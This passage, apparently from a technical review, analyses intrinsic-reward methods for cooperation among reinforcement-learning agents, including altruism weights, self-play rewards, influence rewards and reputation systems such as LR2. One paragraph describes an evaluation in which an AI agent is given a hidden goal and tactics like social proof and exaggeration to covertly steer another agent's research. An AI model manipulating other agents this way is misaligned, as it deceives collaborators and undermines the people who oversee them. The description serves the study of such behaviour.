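In HarvestPatch, uniform populations of altruists, with a target of 90°, earned the most total reward, but it was distributed very unequally. Some agents had to eat the apples even though every agent wanted the others to have them, so most of the population specialised in helping and a few agents specialised in collecting the reward. Because total reward doesn't measure this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones.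 In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

They attribute the difference to diversity, but the evidence is weaker than the medians suggest. There was no uniform population with a 75° target, so the best mixed populations may have done well mainly because of their average angle. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed populations did only slightly better, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among mixed populations, wider variation in angle was associated with a higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

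The effect on individual behaviour is clearer. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also left to clean while there were still apples to eat.

### Rewards found by evolution

Wang and colleagues used evolution to choose the intrinsic reward. A neural network with two hidden units calculated it from the running totals of every player's reward. The agents learned by reinforcement within their lifetimes, while a slower process copied and mutated the more successful reward networks. The experiments used populations of 50 agents, with five playing at a time.

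When each agent had its own reward network and evolution favoured agents with high individual returns, randomly grouped agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without intrinsic rewards, which earned about zero. In Harvest they did only moderately better. A network that leads an agent to help others lowers that agent's return, so evolution selects against it.

Either of two changes solved the problem. The first was to rank agents by how cooperative they had recently been and group those of similar rank, so that helpful agents mostly met each other. These groups earned high returns, but sorting had no benefit without intrinsic rewards. The second was to have all five players in a game share one reward network. Evolution selected this network by the group's total return, but still selected the agents' policies by their individual returns. Even with random matching, this worked as well as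 the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward an agent when other agents received rewards. In Harvest, evolution produced a more complicated network with large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also have to discourage others from taking too much. A weight that works in one game may therefore not work in another.

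### Joining altruism and fairness

A prosocial weight can leave one agent doing all the work, and guilt can equalise rewards without raising them much. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, released in July 2026, combines the two aims in one reward:

u = [a · own^ρ + (1 − a) · partner's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ sets how much equality matters. At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted sum used by Peysakhovich and Lerer, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal returns. With a = 0.5, for example, the formula gives 5 for two returns of 5 at any ρ. For returns of 9 and 1, it also gives 5 at ρ = 1, but only about 3.4 at ρ = 0.2 (own calculation). Agents apply the formula to the rewards each player later collects, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents use rewards already received.

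The main test was a two-agent Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. After a search over settings, the experimenters chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so agents gave their partner's return more weight than their own. Both agents became regular cleaners in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 with inequity aversion and none with selfish learners. Agents trained on the pair's average reward also never shared the cleaning, and they earned 42% less than agents trained with the new method. Their failure shows that learners can settle on a poor division of work even without a conflict of interest.

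When agents put more weight on their partner's return, they cleaned more. When they put more weight on equality, they shared the cleaning and the rewards more evenly but did the same total amount of work. In Harvest, weight on the partner's return did the most to prevent overuse, and weight on equality helped little.

This is an advance over inequity aversion in a small setting, but it provides little evidence of how the method compares with current alternatives. The manuscript has a 2022 conference header, and its comparison methods date from 2018 or earlier. The main comparisons used only two agents, and the one in Harvest used a single random seed. The agents also seldom punished free-riders, and the experiments didn't pair them with selfish partners.

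### What the agent must know about others

All these methods use other players' rewards, at least during training, and those rewards may be private. Even when agents can see them, using them can slow learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if an agent has little influence over others' payoffs, adding those payoffs to its own reward mostly adds noise. The self-play reward doesn't require access to other players' rewards.

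Another possibility is to infer what others want from what they do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) assumes that each agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of the others. If λ is negative, the agent gains from harming them. In the four-coin game at f = 1.5, an agent would contribute if λ exceeded one third, equivalent to w = 0.25 (own calculation).

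The same behaviour can have different causes. A cook who passes ingredients to a partner may want the partner to succeed, or may just want the meal finished. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can tell these motives apart by watching each agent in at least two groups whose members behave differently enough. This works because the agent's own preferences stay the same across the groups, while the effect of its concern for others changes with its partners.

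They tested this on simulated agents in random three-player games, measuring error on a scale where guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.024 when the data showed agents in several groups, and 0.352 when it showed them in only one group.

In a second test, the researchers observed simulated cooks that were slightly hostile to each other, estimated what each one wanted, and built a partner meant to help them. When the estimates came from observations of several groups, the partner was almost as helpful as one that knew the cooks' true rewards. With a rival method that used one group, making the partner more altruistic did not help the cook and sometimes left it worse off, because the estimate was wrong and the partner valued something the cook did not want.

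This method could give a designer an estimate when rewards are private. But it assumes the observed agents already know one another's rewards, and the tests used small environments whose rules the observer also knew.

### Who sets the weight

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the weights, often by searching for those that gave the group the highest return. But if separate designers each want their own agent to earn more, choosing the weights becomes a social dilemma too.

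Suppose two designers build agents for the four-coin game at f = 1.5, and each chooses either a selfish agent or a prosocial one with w above 0.25. Two prosocial agents both contribute, two selfish agents both defect, and a selfish agent exploits a prosocial one. The designers therefore face the original prisoner's dilemma, and each does best by choosing the selfish agent (own calculation). Wang and colleagues' first experiment had a similar result, because individual selection did little to favor reward networks that led agents to help others.

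A selfish designer might still build a guilty agent for a two-player game. Once both agents have finished learning, a guilty agent earns 4 against a selfish one, as much as a selfish agent would, and two guilty agents may earn 6 each. The designer risks only the coins lost while the agent learns that its partner defects. In a larger group, the guilty agent can keep contributing while a free-rider earns more, so the designer again has a reason to build the free-rider.

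## Intrinsic rewards from imagined self-play and from influence

Unlike prosocial and guilty rewards, the self-play reward that Anastassacos and colleagues proposed in 2021 needs only the agent's own payoffs. After each encounter, the agent works out what its policy would earn against a copy of itself, and this imagined payoff makes up a share s of its reward:

reward = (1 − s) × payoff from the game + s × payoff against a copy

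An agent that exploits cooperators does well in the game but badly against its copy, because the copy defects too.

### When the imagined payoff makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose that the agent and its copy both take whatever action the agent has just taken in the game. In the donation game, cooperating costs the agent c whatever its real partner does. In the imagined encounter, cooperating earns b − c and defecting earns nothing. Cooperating therefore changes the agent's reward by

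−(1 − s)c + s(b − c) = sb − c

and it pays when sb > c. In the four-coin public goods game, contributing changes the agent's own payoff by 2f − 4 and raises the payoff against a copy from 4 to 4f. The reward changes by

(1 − s)(2f − 4) + s(4f − 4) = 2f(1 + s) − 4

so contributing pays when f > 2/(1 + s). The two conditions agree, as they should, since the games are the same for f between 1 and 2 (own calculation):

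| Share s from self-play | Cooperating pays when b/c exceeds | Contributing pays when f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

The threshold for f never falls below 1, however large s becomes. So a self-play agent never contributes when contributing would leave the pair worse off, whereas a strongly prosocial agent sometimes does.

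### Hamilton's rule and like meeting like

The condition sb > c has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which evolution favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. Relatedness matters because an individual with a tendency to help is more likely than average to meet others that share it.

The same reasoning works without family ties. Suppose an agent meets its own kind with probability s and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator always loses c, but its chance of meeting another cooperator and receiving b is higher by s than a defector's, so it does better on average when sb > c. Anastassacos and colleagues use this argument to justify their reward. Their agents still meet at random, but they learn partly as if they were meeting their own kind.

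In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) had already studied people with this mixture of aims, who want a high payoff but also want to do what would be best if everyone did the same. They concluded that if people cannot see one another's preferences, evolution gives the second aim a weight equal to the index of assortativity, which is the chance that a member of a type meets that type minus the chance that an outsider does. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* later gave a counterexample to this result and a way to repair it. It also showed that the result fails if people can randomise their choices, in which case any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

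When pairs form at random, the index is zero and the theory favours plain selfishness. Agents in the 2021 experiments met at random, so a designer would have to impose the self-play reward and keep it in place. Without reputations, an agent with s above c/b also keeps cooperating with a defector. Designers who each want their own agent to win face the same dilemma as with prosocial weights.

In the donation game, a self-play share of s has the same effect as adding s times the partner's payoff to the agent's own. The two rewards differ in other games. In the hunting game described earlier, no prosocial weight below 1 gets two foragers to start hunting. If hunting alone has a payoff of −2, a self-play share above 0.75 gets them to start, because the imagined copy hunts too (own calculation).

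Doing what would be best if everyone did it can also harm people outside the game. Two sellers that reason this way should charge more than competitors would, since both earn most at the monopoly price. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) used Alger and Weibull's formula to solve several economic games, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the solutions and then had it set prices against a rival. It charged less than both the original model and a version fine-tuned to be selfish. When the prompt stressed competition, its prices fell below the competitive benchmark. The model had apparently learned a broader idea of morality than the formula contains, so this is weak evidence about how sellers following the formula would set prices.

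### What happened in the 2021 experiments

Anastassacos and colleagues added the self-play reward to the Q-learners described earlier, with stern judging and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. The imagined copy has the agent's own label, and the imagined encounter doesn't change that label. Because the rewards varied more, they trained these agents for longer than the original 10,000 episodes, so the results are not fully comparable with those of the earlier runs.

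The paper is inconsistent about how much self-play it used. Its formula is R = αU + (1 − α)S, where U is the game payoff and S the imagined one, so α = 1 should mean no self-play, but the text treats it as full introspection. The text is probably right, because cooperation was close to 0.5 at α = 1, and the same kind of learner had hardly cooperated when it received only the game payoff. The paper also puts the peak in cooperation at α = 0.8 in one passage and calls 0.6 the optimal level in another. These are self-play shares of 0.8 and 0.6 if the text is right, both far above the threshold of 0.2, or shares of 0.2 and 0.4 if the formula is right.

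Whichever value is correct, the self-play reward raised cooperation substantially, but only to about 75%. At α = 0.6 the agents followed conditional rules almost 90% of the time, but they did not all follow the same one. Some had learned action rule 5, which cooperates with partners labelled 1, and others had learned its mirror image, rule 10.

Under stern judging, agents following rule 5 always have label 1 and agents following rule 10 always have label 0, apart from labelling errors. Agents therefore cooperate with those who follow the same rule and defect against those who follow the other. In a population of 10, a single agent following the other rule reduces cooperation to 80%, two reduce it to 64%, and an even split reduces it to 44% (own calculation). The disagreement also occasionally allowed unconditional defection to return.

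The self-play reward can't determine which label means good, because the copy shares the agent's label and the agent earns the same imagined payoff under either convention. The reward also weakens the incentive to conform. If two of the 10 agents follow rule 10, either would gain about 3.1 per encounter in the game by switching to rule 5, but with a self-play share of 0.6, its training reward would rise by only 1.2 (own calculation).

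Steering agents fix the meaning of the labels, and they worked well in combination with self-play. With α = 0.6, only 5% of the population had to be steering agents to reach at least 90% cooperation, compared with 20% without self-play. Since 5% of 10 agents is half an agent, this result must come from a larger population, whose size the paper doesn't give.

### Which action gets the credit

The thresholds above assume that the imagined encounter reuses the action the agent has just taken, so an agent that tries cooperating immediately gets a higher imagined payoff for that action. If the agent instead draws a new action from its policy, the imagined payoff depends on what the agent usually does and is the same, on average, whichever action it has just taken.

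These are the rewards in the four-coin game at f = 1.5 with s = 0.9, against a partner that contributes and leaving exploration aside (own calculation):

| Imagined action | Reward for contributing | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The action just taken | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Drawn separately, by an agent that usually contributes | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Drawn separately, by an agent that usually defects | 4.2 | 4.3 |

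With separate draws, the reward for defecting is always slightly higher than the reward for contributing. An agent that contributes earns more overall than one that defects, but this difference doesn't appear when an agent compares the rewards for its two actions.

Anastassacos and colleagues don't specify whether the imagined action is the one taken. Orzan and colleagues, who adopted the reward in 2024, use a formula that describes two separate draws, though its notation is loose. The agent draws its real action from its policy given the partner's label, and its imagined action from its policy given its own label. Both sides of the imagined encounter then take the imagined action.

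The results also fit better if the imagined action is drawn separately from the action taken. If the two were the same, a fully introspective agent in the 2021 experiment would get 4 for cooperating and nothing for defecting, so it should learn to cooperate almost always. Cooperation of about 0.5 fits a reward that gives no information about which action to choose.

Orzan and colleagues' tabular learners knew f exactly and received 90% of their reward from self-play. Without reputations, they contributed 51% of the time at f = 1.5. With a shared action, contributing would have been worth 1.7 coins more than defecting. Without the self-play reward, the same learners had reliably learned to defect, even though defecting was worth only 1 coin more than contributing. The self-play reward made no difference to the DQN agents, which already contributed most of the time at this value of f.

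Separate draws can still help in two ways. The first is through the lag between estimates that Banchio and Mantegazza described. If an agent that mostly contributes switches to defecting, its imagined payoff drops, which lowers its estimate for defecting. Its estimate for contributing still includes the earlier, higher imagined payoff, so the agent may switch back.

The other way works through labels. An agent that follows rule 5 imagines cooperation when its own label is 1 and defection when it is 0. Cooperating with a good partner earns label 1, and so a higher imagined payoff in the next encounter. If the agent's state includes its own label, cooperating pays even when no partner acts on labels, provided that

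γs(b − c) > (1 − s)c

With γ close to 1, this is again sb > c (own calculation). However, an agent that always defects imagines mutual defection under either label, so this effect can maintain a conditional rule but can't start one. Reusing the real action in the imagined encounter would avoid this problem, at least when both encounters present the same choice. Neither paper compares the two versions.

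### Rewarding influence over others

In Cleanup, an agent would need a simulator of the whole game to work out how a policy would do against copies of itself. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed rewarding an agent for changing what other agents do. This reward needs no simulated payoffs and no access to other agents' rewards.

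The calculation is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Agent k takes an action, and agent j then has some probability of taking each of its own actions. Agent k substitutes other actions it could have taken and works out j's probabilities after each. Averaging these, weighted by how likely k was to take each action, gives j's behaviour as it would look if j took no notice of k. The influence reward is the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

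influence of k on j = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) · ln [ p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ) ]

The sum runs over j's possible actions. p(aⱼ | aₖ) is the probability that j takes action aⱼ given what k actually did, and p(aⱼ) is that probability averaged over the actions k could have taken. Agent k totals its influence on all the other agents, multiplies the total by a weight, and adds the result to its reward from the game.

Suppose agent k moves or stays still with equal probability, and agent j heads north 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if k stays. Overall, j heads north 50% of the time, so k's reward for moving is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If j ignores k, the reward is zero (own calculation). Over many steps, the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

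In one Cleanup run, a single agent was rewarded for influencing others. It learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Another agent could therefore infer from its movement that there were apples it couldn't see itself. That agent changed course in response, which earned the first agent its influence reward.

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions. The basic one reads the other agents' policies directly. In the second, agents send each other messages and the reward is for influence through those messages. In the third, each agent trains its own network to predict what the others will do, and earns influence only over agents it can see. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training, alongside the scores that Jaques and colleagues list for inequity aversion:

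| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, reading others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, predicting others' actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat self-interested learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The third version is the most practical when agents train separately. It had the best score in Cleanup but the lowest of the three in Harvest. Each score comes from running the best settings found in a random search with five seeds. The Harvest scores exclude runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester makes the apples easier to sustain.

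Later tests have been less encouraging. Heemskerk (2020), in *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards that includes influence, and trained agents on Cleanup and Harvest with PPO. The thesis found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome, but it did not tune the settings, and PPO failed in Harvest. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) used social influence as a comparison method and found that it could produce cooperation, but put the training it needs at around 100 million samples, a figure from Jaques and colleagues' own report, compared with about 5 million for the competing method. Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, drew on influence and curiosity to design a reward that agents use to encourage one another to explore, which is a different aim from resolving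 a social dilemma.

### Why influence need not mean benefit

The influence formula contains no payoffs, so in the example above, k receives the same 0.37 whether j heads north to find food or to escape from k. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others non-cooperatively, and that the result may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence.

They also built a small test in which one agent could open a box that trapped another. A selfish agent never opened it, while an agent rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of runs. But opening the box both helped the trapped agent and changed its behaviour more than any other action, so the test can't separate helping from influencing.

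An influence reward can fail to encourage cooperation when the partner plays tit-for-tat. The partner copies the agent's last action, so both cooperating and defecting influence it. The influence reward for an action is then −ln of the probability that the agent takes it. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time gets 0.11 for cooperating and 2.30 for defecting, because the rare action changes the partner's behaviour more. Its average influence reward would be highest if it cooperated at random half the time (own calculation), and would be low if it cooperated steadily, because its actions would be predictable.

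Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer. The listener learns its actions only from its own reward in the game, so it should ignore messages that don't help it. In 100 training runs per game with different settings and seeds, agents more influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This protection relies on repeated encounters, in which a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that the protection may not hold when agents meet only once.

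The influence reward also relies on a listener that learns from the consequences, which a language model may not do during a conversation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tests for this kind of influence. One agent receives a hidden goal of moving a fellow researcher agent away from its current line of work. In some runs, it also receives a list of tactics, such as social proof and exaggerating the promise of an alternative. The evaluation compares how often the second agent changes direction in these runs and in ordinary collaboration. An agent trained on the influence reward would earn more for changing the other agent's direction, whether or not the new direction was better.

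## Agents that rate one another and are rewarded for a good rating

In the experiments with stern judging, a central observer labelled every agent. Without that observer, the agents have to rate each other, so they must learn how to assign labels as well as how to act on them. Anastassacos and colleagues also tested this harder version in 2021. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent gave each player a label of 0 or 1, based on the player's action and its partner's label.

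### Why judging is harder to learn

A judge earns no reward for judging. It benefits directly from a correct label only if it is next paired with the agent it just rated, when the label can keep it from helping a defector. In a group of 10, the chance of that pairing is one in nine. Reliable labels benefit all the agents, but the benefit is spread across the population and arrives much later, so a learner can hardly trace it to one of its own judgements. Careful judging is therefore a public good, with the same free-rider problem as cooperation.

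Careless judges also weaken the incentive to cooperate. Suppose a share j of judgements follow a rule that rewards cooperating with a good partner and penalises refusing one, and the rest are random. Cooperating then raises an agent's chance of a good label by j instead of by 1, so it pays when

γjxb > c

where x is still the share of partners that act on labels. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and γ = 0.99, the product of j and x must exceed 0.20. If half the population acts on labels, about 40% of judgements must be sound (own calculation).

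Untrained judges are unlikely to provide that. Of the 16 possible assessment rules, only four (1, 3, 9 and 11) give label 1 for cooperating with a partner labelled 1 and label 0 for defecting against one. Four rules do the equivalent when 0 means good, and stern judging is the only rule in both groups. Judges can also cancel each other out. If half of them use rule 3 and the other half use the same rule with the labels swapped, an agent is equally likely to get either label whatever it does (own calculation).

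Meanwhile the agents quickly learn to defect, because the gain is immediate. Once they all defect regardless of labels, a judge gets the same later rewards whichever label it assigns, and its estimates for the two labels differ only by chance. The judge also gets little practice at rating cooperation, because with exploration at 10% and two possible actions, only 5% of actions are cooperative (own calculation).

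### What helped in the 2021 experiments

Without steering agents, the learners settled on defection. When a central observer assigned the labels, making 20% of the population steering agents had been enough to get the learners to cooperate. Here, even when steering agents made up half the population, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Anastassacos and colleagues don't explain how steering agents judge others. If they judge as randomly as untrained learners, cooperating wouldn't be more rewarding than defecting at first, even with this many steering agents.

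The self-play reward adds the payoff an agent would earn against a copy of itself. It worked better than steering agents, but the learners still failed to coordinate on a convention. Combining the two methods raised cooperation to 80% when half the population were steering agents and α, a self-play setting that the paper does not clearly explain, was 0.6. In about 75% of cases, the agents settled on assessment rule 3 (image scoring) and action rule 5 (cooperate only with partners labelled 1).

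This combination is stable only in the weak sense explained earlier, because under rule 3 a selfish learner should help badly labelled partners too. But the learners refused to help them. They may have been copying the pattern that works on average across good and bad partners, without learning how each label would affect their later rewards.

A population in which half the agents never learn is also far from fully decentralised, because someone has to build and run that half.

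### LR2: giving the judge something to learn from

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply the missing incentive by letting an agent's ratings change the rewards that other agents are trained on. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), gives each agent two neural networks. The dilemma policy uses the reputations of the agent and its neighbours to decide whether to cooperate. The evaluation policy gives each neighbour a new rating based on what the neighbours did and how others have rated them.

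In the main experiments, 400 agents sit on a square grid. Each chooses one action per round and plays it against all four neighbours. An agent's reputation runs from 0 to 1 and is a running average of the ratings it receives:

new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × average of the neighbours' latest ratings

A high α makes reputations change slowly. The reputation then scales the payoff used to train the dilemma policy:

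training reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation]

At β = 1 reputation has no effect on the reward. At β = 0.6, the value that matches the paper's main results, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns from 60% of its payoff and an agent with a reputation of 1 learns from all of it.

The order of the updates matters because a rating can influence a neighbour only after the neighbour has learned from it. The agents first play and rate each other, then update their dilemma policies using the scaled reward. They play again with the new policies, and each agent uses its payoffs from this second round to update its evaluation policy, so it can learn which ratings led its neighbours to treat it better. LIO, in which agents learn to give each other incentives, uses the same order.

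LR2 trains the evaluation policy by comparing what an agent earned from each neighbour with its average earnings per neighbour. The published formula sums these differences over all the neighbours, which always gives zero. The program presumably uses them one neighbour at a time, since otherwise the evaluation policy would learn nothing from payoffs. A second term penalises an agent for rating a neighbour differently from how others do. A small weight on agreement (0.2) produced the most cooperation, and in the hardest game tested, weighting agreement as heavily as payoffs produced the least.

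Agents in LR2 have a reason to care how they rate others, which the 2021 learners lacked. They are on a grid and meet the agents they rate again in every round. This makes LR2 closer to direct reciprocity than to a system in which strangers rely on each other's reports. Like payments between agents, ratings work only if the designer of the agent receiving them lets them alter that agent's training.

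### Results on the grid

In these games, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training with each of three methods: LR2, a version in which agents saw reputations but learned from unscaled payoffs, and a baseline that used only the neighbours' past actions.

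| Game | T, S | Past actions only | Reputation seen, reward unscaled | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

The first prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11, and the second has a ratio of about 4.3 (own calculation). Seeing reputations was enough to get agents to cooperate in the first game, but only the scaled reward did so in the second. Similarly, the 2021 Q-learners cooperated more at a ratio of 10 than at 5.

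At first, cooperation fell in these runs because agents had not yet learned to rate defectors badly. The surviving cooperators formed clusters, which grew once ratings improved. By the end of training, defectors had reputations below 0.1, while cooperators had reputations of about 0.75 even in the hardest games that Ren and colleagues examined closely.

These figures help explain the clusters. The next table uses T = 1.30, S = −0.33 and β = 0.6, with a reputation of 0.75 for cooperators and 0 for defectors (own calculation).

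| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff, cooperating | Payoff, defecting | Training reward, cooperating | Training reward, defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.32 | 0 | −1.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.60 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3.90 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.20 | 3.60 | 3.12 |

Defecting always earns the higher payoff, but cooperating earns the higher training reward once three neighbours cooperate. With three cooperating neighbours, cooperating loses this advantage when T rises above about 1.34. In the experiments, cooperation fell from 82% at T = 1.30 to 55% at 1.33, 33% at 1.35 and 15% at 1.37. The threshold matches this drop partly by luck, since slightly different reputations would move it, but the match shows that cooperating has only a small advantage in training reward.

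### When a better reputation makes a loss larger

Multiplying a payoff by reputation works as intended only if the payoff is positive. If the payoff is negative, a better reputation lowers the training reward. In the table, a cooperator surrounded by defectors, the agent that its neighbours exploit most, has a payoff of −1.32. Its training reward is −0.79 with a reputation of 0, −1.19 with a reputation of 0.75, and −1.32 with a perfect reputation (own calculation).

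On this grid the problem affects only isolated cooperators, because one cooperating neighbour is enough to bring the payoff just above zero. It would be worse in a game where payoffs are mostly negative. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every pairwise payoff, which doesn't change what a selfish player should do. An agent with four cooperating neighbours then gets −4 by cooperating and −2.8 by defecting. Scaling with the same reputations changes these to −3.6 and −1.68, which widens the advantage of defecting from 1.2 to 1.92. In the original game, the same scaling turned a disadvantage of 1.2 for cooperators into an advantage of 0.48 (own calculation).

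Judges that learn their own rules might adapt by giving cooperators low ratings. That wouldn't work in a game with both gains and losses, because a cooperator would need a high rating in some rounds and a low one in others. Also, when an agent and all its neighbours defect, its payoff is zero whatever its reputation, so ratings again have no effect once everyone defects. Adding reputation to the payoff instead of multiplying would avoid both problems, but the designer would have to choose a weight suited to the size of the payoffs.

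### What a learned rule adds

Several tests in the appendix to the LR2 paper make its main results look weaker. All these figures are for S = −0.33.

| Setting | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2, β = 0.6 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| LR2, β = 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| LR2, β = 0.7 | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation | 35% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
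| LR2, eight neighbours each | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Fixed simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Fixed stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simple standing did better than LR2 at the two highest values of T, although Ren and colleagues write that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules. Image scoring came within 5 percentage points of LR2 at every value of T, a small gap for averages over five runs. The simplest interpretation is that LR2 agents learn something close to image scoring, since they rate cooperators high and defectors low. If so, learning the rule added little here beyond what the scaled reward provided.

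Image scoring may do better here than in the theory of indirect reciprocity because agents don't have to refuse bad partners. The scaled reward penalises defectors automatically, so image scoring's main flaw, penalising justified refusals, matters less. Stern judging may fail because an agent plays the same action against all four neighbours. An agent that helps three good neighbours must also help a bad fourth, and stern judging penalises it for that.

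The results for free-riders, agents that learn only from their payoffs, are more worrying. When 10% of agents were free-riders, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell by more than half, and at 30% it vanished. Free-riding could easily arise among agents from different companies, because a designer who wants its agent to earn more has a reason to leave out the reputation term. LR2 was also one of the comparison methods that failed in Lin and colleagues' donation game, described earlier, where agents trained with it against fixed opponents gave almost nothing.

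Agents that met random partners cooperated at least 98% of the time when they had one or four partners per round, but never when they had eight. This suggests that clusters help on the grid but aren't essential. The payoffs don't easily explain the failure with eight partners, since an agent needs about the same share of its partners to cooperate. With more judges, each rating has less influence on the other agent's reputation, so a judge may find it harder to learn which ratings work.

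### A motive for reputation, compared with people

An agent can also be motivated to have a good reputation even if no one uses that reputation to scale a payoff. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) gave agents this motive and compared their play in Cleanup with that of 120 people.

The people played in groups of five, for seven episodes in which they could identify each other and seven in which they were anonymous. Half the groups started with each condition, and players earned half a penny per point. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and a display showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and players saw only their own contribution. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested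 them in 24 groups of five for seven episodes.

Each agent's reward was

apples and other game rewards − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. Each agent had its own α between 2.4 and 3.0 and its own β between 0.16 and 0.20. The formula resembles the one for guilt and envy, but it compares work instead of earnings. Falling behind the average costs about 15 times as much as getting the same distance ahead of it.

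The intrinsic term is zero whenever all five agents clean equally, including when none of them cleans, so it doesn't reward cleaning as such. But if one agent happens to clean 1 unit while the others clean nothing, the cleaner loses 0.14 and each of the others loses 0.54, assuming that α = 2.7, β = 0.18 and the average includes the agent itself. One of those others can reduce its loss to 0.11 by also cleaning 1 unit. Once four agents each clean 1 unit, the fifth loses 2.16 unless it joins them (own calculation). A few accidental cleaners can therefore lead the rest of the group to clean too.

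*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, a 2025 account of the same experiment, supports this view. It reports that by the end of training the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples, so its main effect was to help the group discover cleaning.

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable (p < 0.0001 in each case). This is not very surprising for the agents, because their intrinsic reward depends on comparing how much everyone cleaned, and they received accurate figures for this in the identifiable condition but corrupted ones in the anonymous condition. Groups of people and groups of agents also both took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. This similarity is better evidence for the model, because nothing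 in the reward specifies how to organise the work. However, identifiability had a much weaker effect on turn-taking among people than among agents. The F ratio, which is the difference between conditions relative to the variation within them, was 29 for people and 758 for agents.

The 2025 account suggests that turn-taking is easier to learn than keeping to territories. When a player leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer, which signals to the others that someone should take over. Agents could learn that territories work only after several of them had stayed in separate areas by chance.

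The human results do not show why identifiable groups cooperate. The two conditions differed both in whether players could recognise each other and in whether they could see each other's contributions, so either difference could be responsible. Players could also fine one another, giving up 4 points to take 40 from the target, and free-riders are easier to target when their colour and record are visible. Fear of fines may therefore explain part of the effect attributed in the model to a desire for a good reputation. According to the account, other mechanisms may underlie human cooperation in this game.

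It also argues that anonymity should not affect agents with inequity aversion, social value orientation or an influence reward, because their rewards don't depend on who is who. This is plausible, but the argument rests only on the reward formulas. The reputation model is also limited, because every agent knows from the start that cleaning is what counts toward reputation. The designers have in effect fixed the assessment rule, and agents learn only how to respond to it.

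### Spreading opinions by gossip

On a larger map, no agent sees everything the others do. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, October 2026) studies what happens when agents share their opinions of third parties.

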